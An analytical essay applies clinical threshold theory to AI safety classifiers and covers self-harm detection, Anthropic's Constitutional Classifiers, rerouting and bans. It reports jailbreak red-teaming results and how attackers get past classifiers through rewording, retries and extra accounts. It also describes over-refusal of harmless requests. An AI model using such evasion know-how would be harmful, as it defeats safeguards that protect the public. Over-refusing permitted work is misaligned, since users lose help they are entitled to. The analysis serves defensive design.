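The benefit of moving a conversation to a safer model depends on which model the user already has. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones from OpenAI's updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Switching to the updated model could therefore make a real difference to the answer a GPT-4o user gets, but it would make none for someone already using the updated model. The comparison also measured the quality of the answers, not what happened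 to the people who read them, and the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

There is even less evidence about outcomes. The Ash audit recorded whether users were given a helpline number, but not whether they called it. OpenAI justifies Trusted Contact by citing expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but its announcement has no results for people whose contacts received a notice. NPR reports that the feature may be hard for someone already in crisis to set up, and it can't help anyone who hasn't set it up, whatever the cutoff.

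The closest evidence for a banner's effect comes from the trials of follow-up by phone, postcard or home visit that Ross and colleagues used. In those trials, follow-up reduced suicide attempts by 17% (95% confidence interval 3% to 29%). A banner is a much weaker intervention than a series of phone calls, so its effect could be close to zero, or even slightly negative if users learn to hide their distress to avoid it.

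Uncertainty about how much a notice helps matters more than most of the uncertainty about the detector's accuracy. If a notice to a trusted contact helps half as much as the company assumes, so that B is 4.5 instead of 9, the threshold for sending it rises from 10% to 18%. The company could not discover this mistake by improving the detector.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel want large randomized trials of suicide prediction models. Such trials are slow and expensive in hospitals, but a chatbot company could run one more cheaply among conversations that score close to the cutoff, where it is least sure what to do. It could show a helpline banner in a random half of these conversations and compare how many users in each half go on to contact a helpline. Withholding the banner from the other half is easier to defend because the company doesn't know whether it works in borderline conversations.

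## What cutoffs follow for detecting dangerous misuse?

OpenAI can estimate how often its users talk about suicide. It would be very hard to estimate how often people seek serious help with a biological weapon, because so few do, and nobody knows how much damage one missed case would cause. Developers of misuse detectors therefore seldom calculate a treatment threshold. Unlike clinicians, most start with a false-positive budget, which is the largest share of harmless traffic they are willing to flag. They then set the cutoff that produces this share and accept the resulting sensitivity.

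*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formalizes this as a problem in which a developer sets a limit on false positives and the monitor should catch as much misuse as possible within that limit. The problem does not include B, H or prevalence. The paper reports sensitivity at a false-positive rate below 10% rather than the F1 score, because F1 depends on prevalence, and misuse is rare in real traffic but common in a benchmark.

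A 10% cap on the false-positive rate is far too loose for a classifier that refuses requests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied rates from 0.1% to 10%, because performance at low rates determines whether a company can use a classifier in production. They assume that harmful requests are a negligible share of real traffic. If so, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and a company can estimate the false-positive rate from the share of requests flagged.

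### One refusal in 2,000

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. They guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version on 10,000 automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

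*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its main comparisons use cutoffs that would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The researchers measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic and red-teamed each system by offering outsiders rewards for breaking it. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

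| System | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Final production version | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

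Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusal rate for the final version, comparing its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. The previous-generation system in the paper's table refused 0.073%, which is a fairer comparison and makes the drop about a third. The reduction in compute is much larger and less open to dispute.

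The table also shows that a budget set on one dataset doesn't carry over exactly to another. The first two systems both refused 0.1% of WildChat at their cutoffs, but one refused nearly twice as much of Anthropic's traffic as the other.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, and none found an approach that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. However, they found only one high-risk vulnerability, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such vulnerabilities is wide, from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, and includes the previous generation's rate of 1.9. Experts outside the reward program broke the two-stage version on all eight questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

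These figures measure how hard it is for a determined attacker to get past the classifier. None of them measures sensitivity in the clinical sense, which would be the share of dangerous exchanges in real traffic that the classifier catches.

### The values a budget implies

A company that adopts a budget implicitly sets a minimum for B/H. Suppose that 1 exchange in 10 million is dangerous, that the classifier catches 90% of those, and that it flags 0.05% of all exchanges. Ten million exchanges then produce 5,000 flags and, on average, 0.9 catches, or about 5,600 wrong refusals per catch. By the predictive-value rule, the classifier does more good than harm only if B is more than about 5,600 times H.

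The result is very sensitive to prevalence:

| Dangerous exchanges | Share of flags that are right | Wrong refusals per catch, 0.05% flagged | Wrong refusals per catch, 0.38% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 4.6 | 41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 55 | 421 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.18% | 555 | 4,220 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.018% | 5,560 | 42,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0018% | 55,600 | 422,000 |

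(The second column is for a flag rate of 0.05%.)

A ratio of 5,600 isn't hard to justify for weapons that could kill thousands of people. If a wrong refusal costs a user a dollar's worth of time, the ratio is justified when a dangerous exchange does more than $5,600 of damage on average. An exchange with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster exceeds that, with an expected damage of $10,000.

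This only shows that the classifier is better than nothing. It doesn't show that 0.05% is the right budget, which depends on the exchanges that score close to the cutoff. The figures below use invented sensitivities, since Anthropic hasn't published real ones for a range of cutoffs, and a prevalence of 1 in 10 million:

| Budget | Sensitivity (invented) | Wrong refusals per catch, on average | Wrong refusals per extra catch, compared with the row above |
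|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70% | 1,430 | – |
| 0.05% | 90% | 5,560 | 20,000 |
| 0.10% | 92% | 10,900 | 250,000 |
| 0.38% | 95% | 40,000 | 933,000 |

Going from 0.05% to 0.1% adds 5,000 refusals per 10 million exchanges and catches an extra 0.02 of a case, which is 250,000 refusals per extra case caught. A company that chooses 0.05% from this list is therefore acting as if B/H were between 20,000 and 250,000, even though that cutoff averages only 5,560 refusals per case caught. The ROC slope rule gives the same cutoff. If B/H is 100,000, the best cutoff is where the slope of the curve is 100. The slope is 500 between the first two rows and 40 between the next two, so the company should stop at 0.05%.

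A company can't check a cutoff for dangerous misuse by having people read 1,000 exchanges that score near it, as it can for a self-harm detector. If B/H is 100,000, about 1 in 100,000 exchanges at the best cutoff is dangerous, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would almost certainly find nothing dangerous. The reviewer would probably also find nothing if the cutoff were ten times too strict or too loose.

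### The two-stage classifier as a test

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ has two cutoffs. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. About 5.5% of exchanges pass the first cutoff and go to a larger classifier. The system refuses if the combined score from the probe and the classifier passes the second cutoff, which happens in about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

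Escalation corresponds to ordering a test, and refusal to treatment. Suppose that B is 100,000 and H is 1. Let the larger classifier have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.1%, and let running it do a thousandth as much harm as a wrong refusal, for the computing time and the delay. The formulas for the two clinical thresholds give:

testing threshold = (0.009 × 1 + 0.001) / (0.009 × 1 + 0.9 × 100,000) = about 1 in 9 million

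test-treatment threshold = (0.991 × 1 − 0.001) / (0.991 × 1 + 0.1 × 100,000) = about 1 in 10,000

Without a larger classifier, the company would have to refuse every exchange with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Having one lets the probe escalate exchanges at a threshold about 90 times lower. This testing threshold is barely above the assumed prevalence of 1 in 10 million, so any exchange that looks even slightly more suspicious than average is worth a second check. The threshold can be this low because a false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing and the user never notices it.

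The same theory suggests refusing a request at once when the probe rates it as very likely harmful, which Anthropic's system doesn't do. In earlier work, Cunningham and colleagues mention a possible improvement of this kind, in which the first stage sorts requests into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and sends only the unsure ones to the next stage. These are Pauker and Kassirer's three zones. The gain would be small for Anthropic, though, because the larger classifier runs on so little of the traffic.

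The savings come from a short formula in the same work:

total cost = cost of the first stage + share of harmless traffic escalated × cost of the second stage

In the two-stage version in the table, the first stage was a classifier a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two stages together average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold reduction.

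A two-stage system can miss more dangerous exchanges than the larger classifier would alone, because the larger classifier only sees what the probe flags. If the probe flags 95% of dangerous exchanges and the larger classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Attackers may also find the probe easier to fool than the larger classifier.

Combining the stages helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the larger classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than those of two ordinary classifiers. The system therefore keeps the probe's score after escalation and gives it a weight of 55% in the final decision.

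### Rerouting instead of refusing

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it rerouted flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called an answer from that model a far better experience than being refused. Because rerouting is milder than refusal, it has a smaller H and so a lower threshold.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* contains figures that give a rough idea of how much less harm a wrongful reroute does than a wrongful refusal. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. If a refusal loses the user 22.8 points and a reroute loses the 5.2-point difference, a wrongful reroute does about 23% as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

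Rerouting also lowers B, because the weaker model may still give a malicious user some help. Its threshold is lower than the threshold for refusing only if it removes a larger share of the danger than the share of the harm that remains, here 23%. Suppose that it removes 90%. With B at 100,000 and H at 1 for a refusal, rerouting has a B of 90,000 and an H of 0.23. The company then has three options:

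| Probability that the exchange is dangerous | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 391,000 | Let the stronger model answer |
| 1 in 391,000 to 1 in 13,000 | Reroute to the weaker model |
| Above 1 in 13,000 | Refuse |

If refusal were the only option, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000. Adding the milder action means intervening with more people but refusing fewer.

The same flag can have a different H depending on how a customer reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), flagged requests in its own apps went to Opus 4.8 automatically, while flagged requests from developers who connected directly to Fable 5 were blocked by default, unless the developer had set up a fallback. If the danger is the same in both places, the cutoff should be higher for developers whose requests are blocked. Charging for a blocked request also adds to the harm of a false positive. As of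 September 2026, Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks by charging for some requests that its newer Opus 5 models block before answering. It does this only for the types of classifier with the fewest false positives, which limits the extra harm to innocent users.

With Fable 5, Anthropic also stopped putting the false-positive budget first. Its developer guide says the safeguards were tuned first for robustness, and the system card says the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The launch rate of under 5% of sessions could be up to a hundred times the earlier 0.05%, though the two aren't strictly comparable because a session contains many exchanges and the new classifiers covered more subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker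 model.

Both changes are in the direction that the clinical theory recommends, since Anthropic believed that a more capable model had raised B, and rerouting had lowered H. But the theory doesn't show that the changes were the right size, because Anthropic published no estimate of B or H.

The company has since loosened the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, in addition to the reduction in biology. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude. Losing customers is a harm that a company notices without doing any research, so it may find H easier to take seriously than B.

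### When reviewers are the limit

Rerouting and refusal are automatic, so a classifier can trigger them any number of times. A ban or a report to the police usually needs a person to read the case first, and a team can read only a limited number of cases.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) adapts net benefit to this problem. Its "realized net benefit" counts only the benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. One example is a model that recommends patients for intensive care in a hospital with three free beds.

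In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the test flagged 80 sick patients and 180 healthy ones, for a net benefit of 0.06 at a threshold of 10%. If the hospital can treat only 100 of the 260 and takes them in the order they arrive, it treats about 31 sick patients and 69 healthy ones, and the realized net benefit falls to 0.023. A better model might not help much, because the hospital is short of treatment capacity, not correct flags. Singh and colleagues suggest that hospitals avoid using models where they expect such limits to matter a lot, or find ways around the limits, such as converting other beds.

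Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 exchanges a day and reviewers can read only 500. If they pick at random, they will miss about nine-tenths of the dangerous exchanges that the classifier flagged. Reading the 500 with the highest scores would be better, and it amounts to setting a second, higher cutoff for review.

That cutoff should rise and fall with the reviewers' workload. When the queue is full, reading one case means leaving another unread, so the harm of a review includes the chance of missing misuse in the unread case. When the queue is short, reviewers have time to look at cases with weaker evidence.

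A company can review more exchanges by hiring more reviewers. Suppose one more reviewer could read 200 exchanges a day, 1 in 50,000 of the unread exchanges is dangerous, and the reviewer costs $400 a day. The company would find one more dangerous exchange every 250 days on average, at a cost of $100,000. If it thinks catching a would-be bomb-maker is worth more than that, it should hire the reviewer instead of treating the current team's capacity as fixed.

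### When the benefit is an averted catastrophe

All these calculations need a value for B, and for catastrophic misuse, B is the number people know least about. It depends on how much damage an attack would do and the chance that one unblocked exchange leads to one. Reasonable people could differ on that chance by a factor of a million.

Suppose that a catastrophe costs $1 trillion and a wrong refusal costs $1. For the classifier in the first example, with a 0.05% flag rate, 90% sensitivity and 1 dangerous exchange in 10 million, the predictive-value rule gives a useful range of thresholds from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5,600. Three guesses about the chance of catastrophe lead to three different policies:

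| Chance that one dangerous exchange leads to catastrophe | B | Treatment threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | Refuse nothing |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | 1 in 1 million | Use the classifier |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | Refuse everything |

Refusing everything would mean not offering the model, or blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology. Anthropic explained that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for the classifier to be ready would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Blocking one subject refuses fewer harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops, because dangerous requests are more concentrated in that subject. If 1% of exchanges concern biology and these include all the dangerous ones, blocking all of biology is better than using the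 classifier once B is more than about a million times H. For blocking every exchange on every subject to be better, B would have to be more than about 100 million times H.

A company that is uncertain about B can still calculate a threshold. The expected gain from acting is proportional to B, so the company can use the average of its guesses, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. But the largest guess dominates the average. If the company gives the last row of the table a probability of 1%, that row alone adds $10 million to the average, and the threshold is about 1 in 10 million whatever the other rows contain. The cutoff then depends mostly on the probability the company assigns to the scenario with the least evidence.

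B also counts only the harm that a refusal prevents, which may be less than the total damage an attacker could do. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, reflects this by rating a jailbreak partly on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that revealed the serious Log4Shell software flaw would have rated highly before anyone knew of the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. Each step on the scale is several times more serious than the last, which seems right for a quantity this uncertain.

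By that standard, one of Anthropic's changes is hard to justify. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique over 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding. Yet in the company's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration attack. If those results are right, B for blocking that technique was close to zero, and the new classifier added very little security despite the extra false alarms. The change may have helped to get the restrictions lifted, which benefits Anthropic and its customers but doesn't stop attackers.

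A decision curve for this kind of classifier would need to cover thresholds from one in a million or lower up to about one in a thousand. A logarithmic scale would make it easy to draw, but the curve would depend on two numbers that companies can barely measure.

The first is prevalence. If reviewers read a million randomly chosen exchanges and found nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the rate assumed here. The second is sensitivity. If the classifier misses one dangerous exchange per 100 million exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 100 million unflagged exchanges to find one miss.

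Companies use staged attacks instead, but these are a poor guide to sensitivity in real traffic. The system card reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on a test of software exploitation. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and the result doesn't show how much the model had already done by then. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if the monitor raises a flag between an AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task, since stolen data can't be recalled. A correct flag that comes late may therefore have a B close to zero.

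Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. In its system card, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, "with significant uncertainty", and gives no number.

### Budgets as a response to ignorance

The best argument for a false-positive budget is that it uses the one quantity a company can measure well. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges contain about 500 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. A budget also lets a company compare two classifiers without agreeing on B, since the one that catches more at the same false-positive rate is better at that rate, whatever a catch is worth. Finally, a budget limits how much harm a speculative guess can do to ordinary users,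 because without a cap, anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster can justify refusing almost anything.

A budget may also be less arbitrary than it looks. If sensitivity rises steeply up to some flag rate and then levels off, the same cutoff is best over a wide range of values of B/H. Sensitivity follows this pattern in the table of invented figures, where 0.05% was the best of the four budgets for any B/H from 20,000 to 250,000. However, that range covers only a factor of about 12, and the guesses about B differ by a factor of a million.

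The case against budgets is that they still depend on a value judgment but hide it, as does any cutoff set from ranks alone. The number may come from what customers will tolerate, which is evidence about H but not about B. A fixed budget also doesn't adjust when a new model gives attackers more help, though the cutoff should then be lower.

It seems sensible to keep the budget but publish the values it implies. Anthropic could say, for example, that it assumes at least 1 dangerous exchange in 10 million and would accept up to 20,000 wrong refusals to catch one more. Biologists and security experts could then dispute those numbers, which they can't do when given only the 0.05% figure.

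The clinical theory is also more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one, because an adjustment requires only ratios. The ROC slope at the best cutoff is proportional to H and inversely proportional to both B and prevalence, so a company can calculate how the slope should change from the relative changes in these three quantities, without knowing their actual values. If tests suggest that a new model makes a dangerous exchange ten times as harmful, the slope should fall to a tenth of its old value. If the company switches from refusal to rerouting, the slope should fall to about a quarter of its old value, based on the figures used earlier.

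The slope should be steeper for users who are less likely to be attackers. Anthropic already applies this idea in its Cyber Verification Program, which interrupts verified security professionals less often and has had three levels of access since October 2026. If verification makes attackers 100 times rarer in this group than among other users, a request should have to look 100 times more suspicious before the classifier blocks it. The adjustment should be even larger if wrongly refusing someone whose job is to find security flaws does more harm than wrongly refusing other users.

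## What happens when users react to the cutoff?

AI users can change their behavior in response to a classifier, whereas a tumor doesn't change when a doctor lowers the treatment threshold. Someone whose request is blocked can try again, reword it, give up or go to a competitor, and someone who is afraid of being flagged may never send the message. These reactions change the inputs to the clinical formula, and some change which cutoff is best.

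### Repeated attempts

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and a user makes 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A user who needs only one answer therefore has a 63% chance of getting it. Blocking any single request has correspondingly little benefit, because the user can keep trying until one succeeds.

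If the company instead bans the account at the first flag, the user gets an answer only when the first attempt gets through, which has a 1% chance. If the plan needs five separate answers, the chance of getting all five before a flag is 1 in 10 billion.

Harmless users collect flags too, though. Suppose that each harmless request has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about the refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, and that an ordinary user sends 1,000 requests a year:

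| The company bans the account after | Chance that an attacker gets at least one answer | Share of harmless users banned in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No number of flags | 63% | 0% |
| 1 flag | 1.0% | 39% |
| 2 flags | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 flags | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 flags | 4.9% | 0.02% |

Waiting for a third flag instead of the first prevents nearly all the wrongful bans and raises the attacker's chance by only two percentage points. No cutoff on single messages could do this. To decide whether to ban a user, the company should therefore estimate the probability that the user is dangerous from everything the account has sent, and compare that with the treatment threshold. Three flags in three requests are much stronger evidence than three flags in 3,000.

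Breast cancer screening shows how false alarms add up for one person. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied about 900,000 women. An annual digital mammogram led to a false alarm 8.2% of the time, but over ten years of annual screening the chance of at least one was 56.3%, close to the 57.5% expected if errors were independent. But among women in their forties, the ten-year chance was 40% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 74% for those with mostly dense tissue.

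Security researchers and crime novelists are in a similar position to the women with dense tissue. If users are banned at their third flag, someone whose work triggers false alarms ten times as often as average has an 88% chance of being wrongly banned within a year.

### When attempts are correlated

Independence is a poor assumption when the same test is repeated. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a stool test for bowel cancer in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. If two tests were independent and doctors acted on either positive result, sensitivity would rise from 90% to 99% and specificity would fall from 90.1% to 81.1%. Positive correlation is more plausible, and it makes both changes smaller. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, the second test then catches a smaller share of the cases that the first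 one missed.

Chatbot users often repeat themselves exactly. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 1.5 million user messages and found that 37.4% of the flagged ones were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. A classifier will usually give the same text the same score, so resending a message adds little to the chance of getting it past the cutoff.

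Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose half of them get through 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts only 43% of attackers have succeeded, and the figure can never exceed 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyzes the same effect in AI models that make many attempts at benchmark problems. The chance of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate across many problems can fall much more slowly if enough of them are very hard.

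Correlation therefore makes the 63% too pessimistic, but it also makes each success more dangerous. Someone who has found a gap in the classifier can probably use it again, and a ban based on flags doesn't stop a user who is no longer flagged. Others may copy the method. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards became public. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, because people need time to carry out a plan. They propose that companies keep testing their safeguards after launch and correct any serious weakness within a month.

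### Accounts and people

Companies ban accounts, and one person can have several. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police released the shooter's name. In the earlier example, an attacker with one account, banned at the first flag, has a 1% chance of getting an answer. With ten such accounts, the chance rises to 9.6%.

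Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as lost time for the attacker. They suggest that people who test the safeguards keep their accounts after a violation but have extra hours added to their score. A separate team estimates how many hours to add by trying to get past the company's identity checks. Stricter checks make each new account harder for an attacker to get, but they also add to H, because every harmless user has to go through them and give up some privacy.

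User-level decisions also don't suit every classifier. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors that flag risk factors for psychological harm in an AI's responses. It warns that these detections are not evidence of harm to any individual and that nobody should use them to judge specific users. Adding up a user's detections over a year wouldn't fix this, because they measure how the AI behaved.

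### When users change the score

Some users respond by changing the information the classifier receives. Researchers call this problem strategic classification, and *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) traces it to papers from 2011 and 2016. The usual example is a loan applicant who takes out more credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming more likely to repay.

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), a test score separates qualified people from unqualified ones, but people can inflate their scores. The best response is to require a higher score than would otherwise be necessary. Users of a safety classifier want a low score, so its cutoff should be lower instead. Suppose that requests above 0.5 are dangerous and that rewording can lower any score by up to 0.2. A cutoff of 0.3 then stops every dangerous request, because rewording can't bring any of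 them below it.

Harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5 now trigger a flag as well, unless those users also reword. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) counts no loss from this kind of rewording, because a deserving person ends up with the right result. This makes the classifier look better than it is, because rewording wastes the user's time. Many harmless users also won't know that they need to reword, and attackers have more reason to find out.

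*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds real improvement as a third choice, alongside gaming the classifier and doing nothing. When improvement is easy, people choose it before gaming becomes attractive. A loose equivalent for AI companies is to give security professionals a quick way to prove who they are, so that they have less reason to disguise their requests.

Rewording doesn't change the treatment threshold, but it changes how likely a conversation with a given score is to be dangerous. If attackers learn to score 0.4, a conversation with that score is more likely to be dangerous than it was when the company calibrated the classifier. The company therefore has to choose the cutoff that works best on the scores it will see after people adapt, which it can't get from earlier data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024)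 sets up the problem this way, with a firm that minimizes its expected losses while accounting for how people respond to the cutoff.

### Deterrence

Deterrence can change the treatment threshold itself. Suppose people would make 1,000 dangerous attempts a month if nobody checked, and eight fewer for each percentage point of sensitivity. At the current cutoff, sensitivity is 50%, so people make 600 attempts and 300 get through. A lower cutoff would raise sensitivity to 60% and add 690 false alarms. B is 9 and H is 1, so the treatment threshold is 10%.

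If users didn't change their behavior, the lower cutoff would catch 60 more attempts. Those catches would be worth 540 units, less than the 690 units of harm from the extra false alarms. Only 60 of the 750 extra flags (8%) would be correct, which is below the threshold, so the company should keep the current cutoff.

But people react to the higher sensitivity and make 520 attempts instead of 600. Only 208 get through, 92 fewer than before. That reduction is worth 828 units, so the lower cutoff is better after all. The fixed-behavior calculation doesn't account for the 32 attempts that would have got through the new cutoff but that people no longer make.

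Let r be the number of such attempts for each extra catch, here 32/60, or 0.53. The treatment threshold becomes:

H / ((1 + r) × B + H)

This comes to 6.8% instead of 10%. The company could easily reverse the change by mistake. After the cutoff falls, reviewers will find that only 7% of the extra flags are correct (52 of 742), because the policy has reduced the number of attempts. The new cutoff would then look too low by the clinical formula.

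Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, makes the general version of this argument for courts in *Burden of Proof* (2012). He asks how strong the evidence should be before a court holds someone liable. The usual answer is a probability, such as "more likely than not" in American civil cases. Kaplow objects that this treats people's behavior as fixed, when the main purpose of much of the law is to change it. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also chills harmless ones, meaning that people avoid them for fear of being punished by mistake.

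In one of Kaplow's examples, a lower evidence threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act causes 300 in harm to others, society gains about 195 from each person deterred. The expected penalty for a similar-looking harmless act rises from 10 to 12, which deters people who would have gained about 11 from it. With these numbers, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful one.

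How much a change in the cutoff deters people depends on how many of them are close to giving up. A small change may discourage a bored teenager but have no effect on a determined attacker, however dangerous. Kaplow acknowledges that this number is hard to find and varies greatly between settings.

The argument also weakens positive predictive value as a test of a policy. Kaplow points out that if a legal system deterred every violation and rarely made mistakes, its few findings of liability would all be wrong, because there would be no violators to catch. A classifier like that would have a positive predictive value of zero and would look worthless by that measure, even though it prevented all misuse.

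Kaplow treats medicine as a different kind of decision. A doctor chooses what to do next for a patient who already has the disease, and an agency makes a similar choice when it decides whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Some decisions combine this kind of choice with deterrence. Taking away a drunk driver's license keeps that driver off the road and discourages others, so the best threshold is a weighted average of the two calculations. Refusing a single dangerous request is mostly like a medical decision. A ban or a police report is mixed, because it stops one user and may also discourage others.

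Kaplow's earlier *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* explains that a court that cares only about deterrence should maximize the difference between the chance of punishing the guilty and the chance of punishing the innocent. False alarms weaken deterrence because people have less reason to behave if they might be punished anyway. If a classifier checks everyone, the difference is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is the Youden index. Maximizing this index did badly in the clinical setting, and it stops being the right rule here once the harm from chilling desirable behavior counts too.

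People can be deterred only by consequences they know about. In June 2026, Anthropic said its AI would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Telling users is fairer to the harmless ones and may discourage some attackers, but other attackers also learn that they need to try something else.

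### Inspection games

An inspection game makes the company react as well. In the version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), an inspection costs k and catching an offender earns r (a reward here, unrelated to the r above). An offender gains g from the crime and pays a penalty p if an inspector catches them. If the inspector always inspected, nobody would offend, and inspecting would be a waste of money. If the inspector never inspected, everyone would offend. The game settles where both sides are indifferent:

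share of people who offend = k / r

share of people inspected = g / p

Suppose that reviewing an account costs $5 and catching a misuser is worth $500. Then 1% of users offend. This is also the treatment threshold for a review, since H is $5, B is $495 and 5/(495 + 5) is 1%. A company that reviews accounts only when the clinical formula justifies it will therefore tend to have misuse at the level where reviews just break even.

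Harsher penalties don't reduce misuse in this game. If misuse gains the offender 10 units and the penalty is 100, the company reviews 10% of accounts. Doubling the penalty cuts that to 5% but leaves misuse at 1%. The 2025 paper treats such results as a limitation of the classical theory and turns to evolutionary models.

The company can do better by committing to a review rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that in a game with a limited number of inspections, an inspector who commits to the equilibrium strategy can get the other side to obey the law for as long as inspections remain. In the example, a credible promise to review slightly more than 10% of accounts would leave a self-interested user with no reason to offend. The company would have to keep paying for the reviews even though they would then find almost nothing.

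Deterrence also depends on how often reviews catch misusers. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes the chance that an inspector misses an offender. If a review catches only half of misusers, the company has to review twice as many accounts to deter them. Reviews won't deter people who don't care about the penalty, and these may include the most dangerous users.

### Displacement

Blocking or deterring a user achieves little if the user can get the same help elsewhere. If 40% of the people a company blocks or deters get equivalent help from another model, B falls by 40%. In the deterrence example, the 92 prevented successes become about 55, worth 497 units, and the lower cutoff no longer justifies its 690 units of harm.

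The baseline in Clymer and colleagues' model addresses part of this problem. They estimate the risk with the AI assistant and its safeguards, then subtract the risk that would exist if the company had never released the assistant. People differ in how much time they will spend on a harmful project, and safeguards work by making the project take longer.

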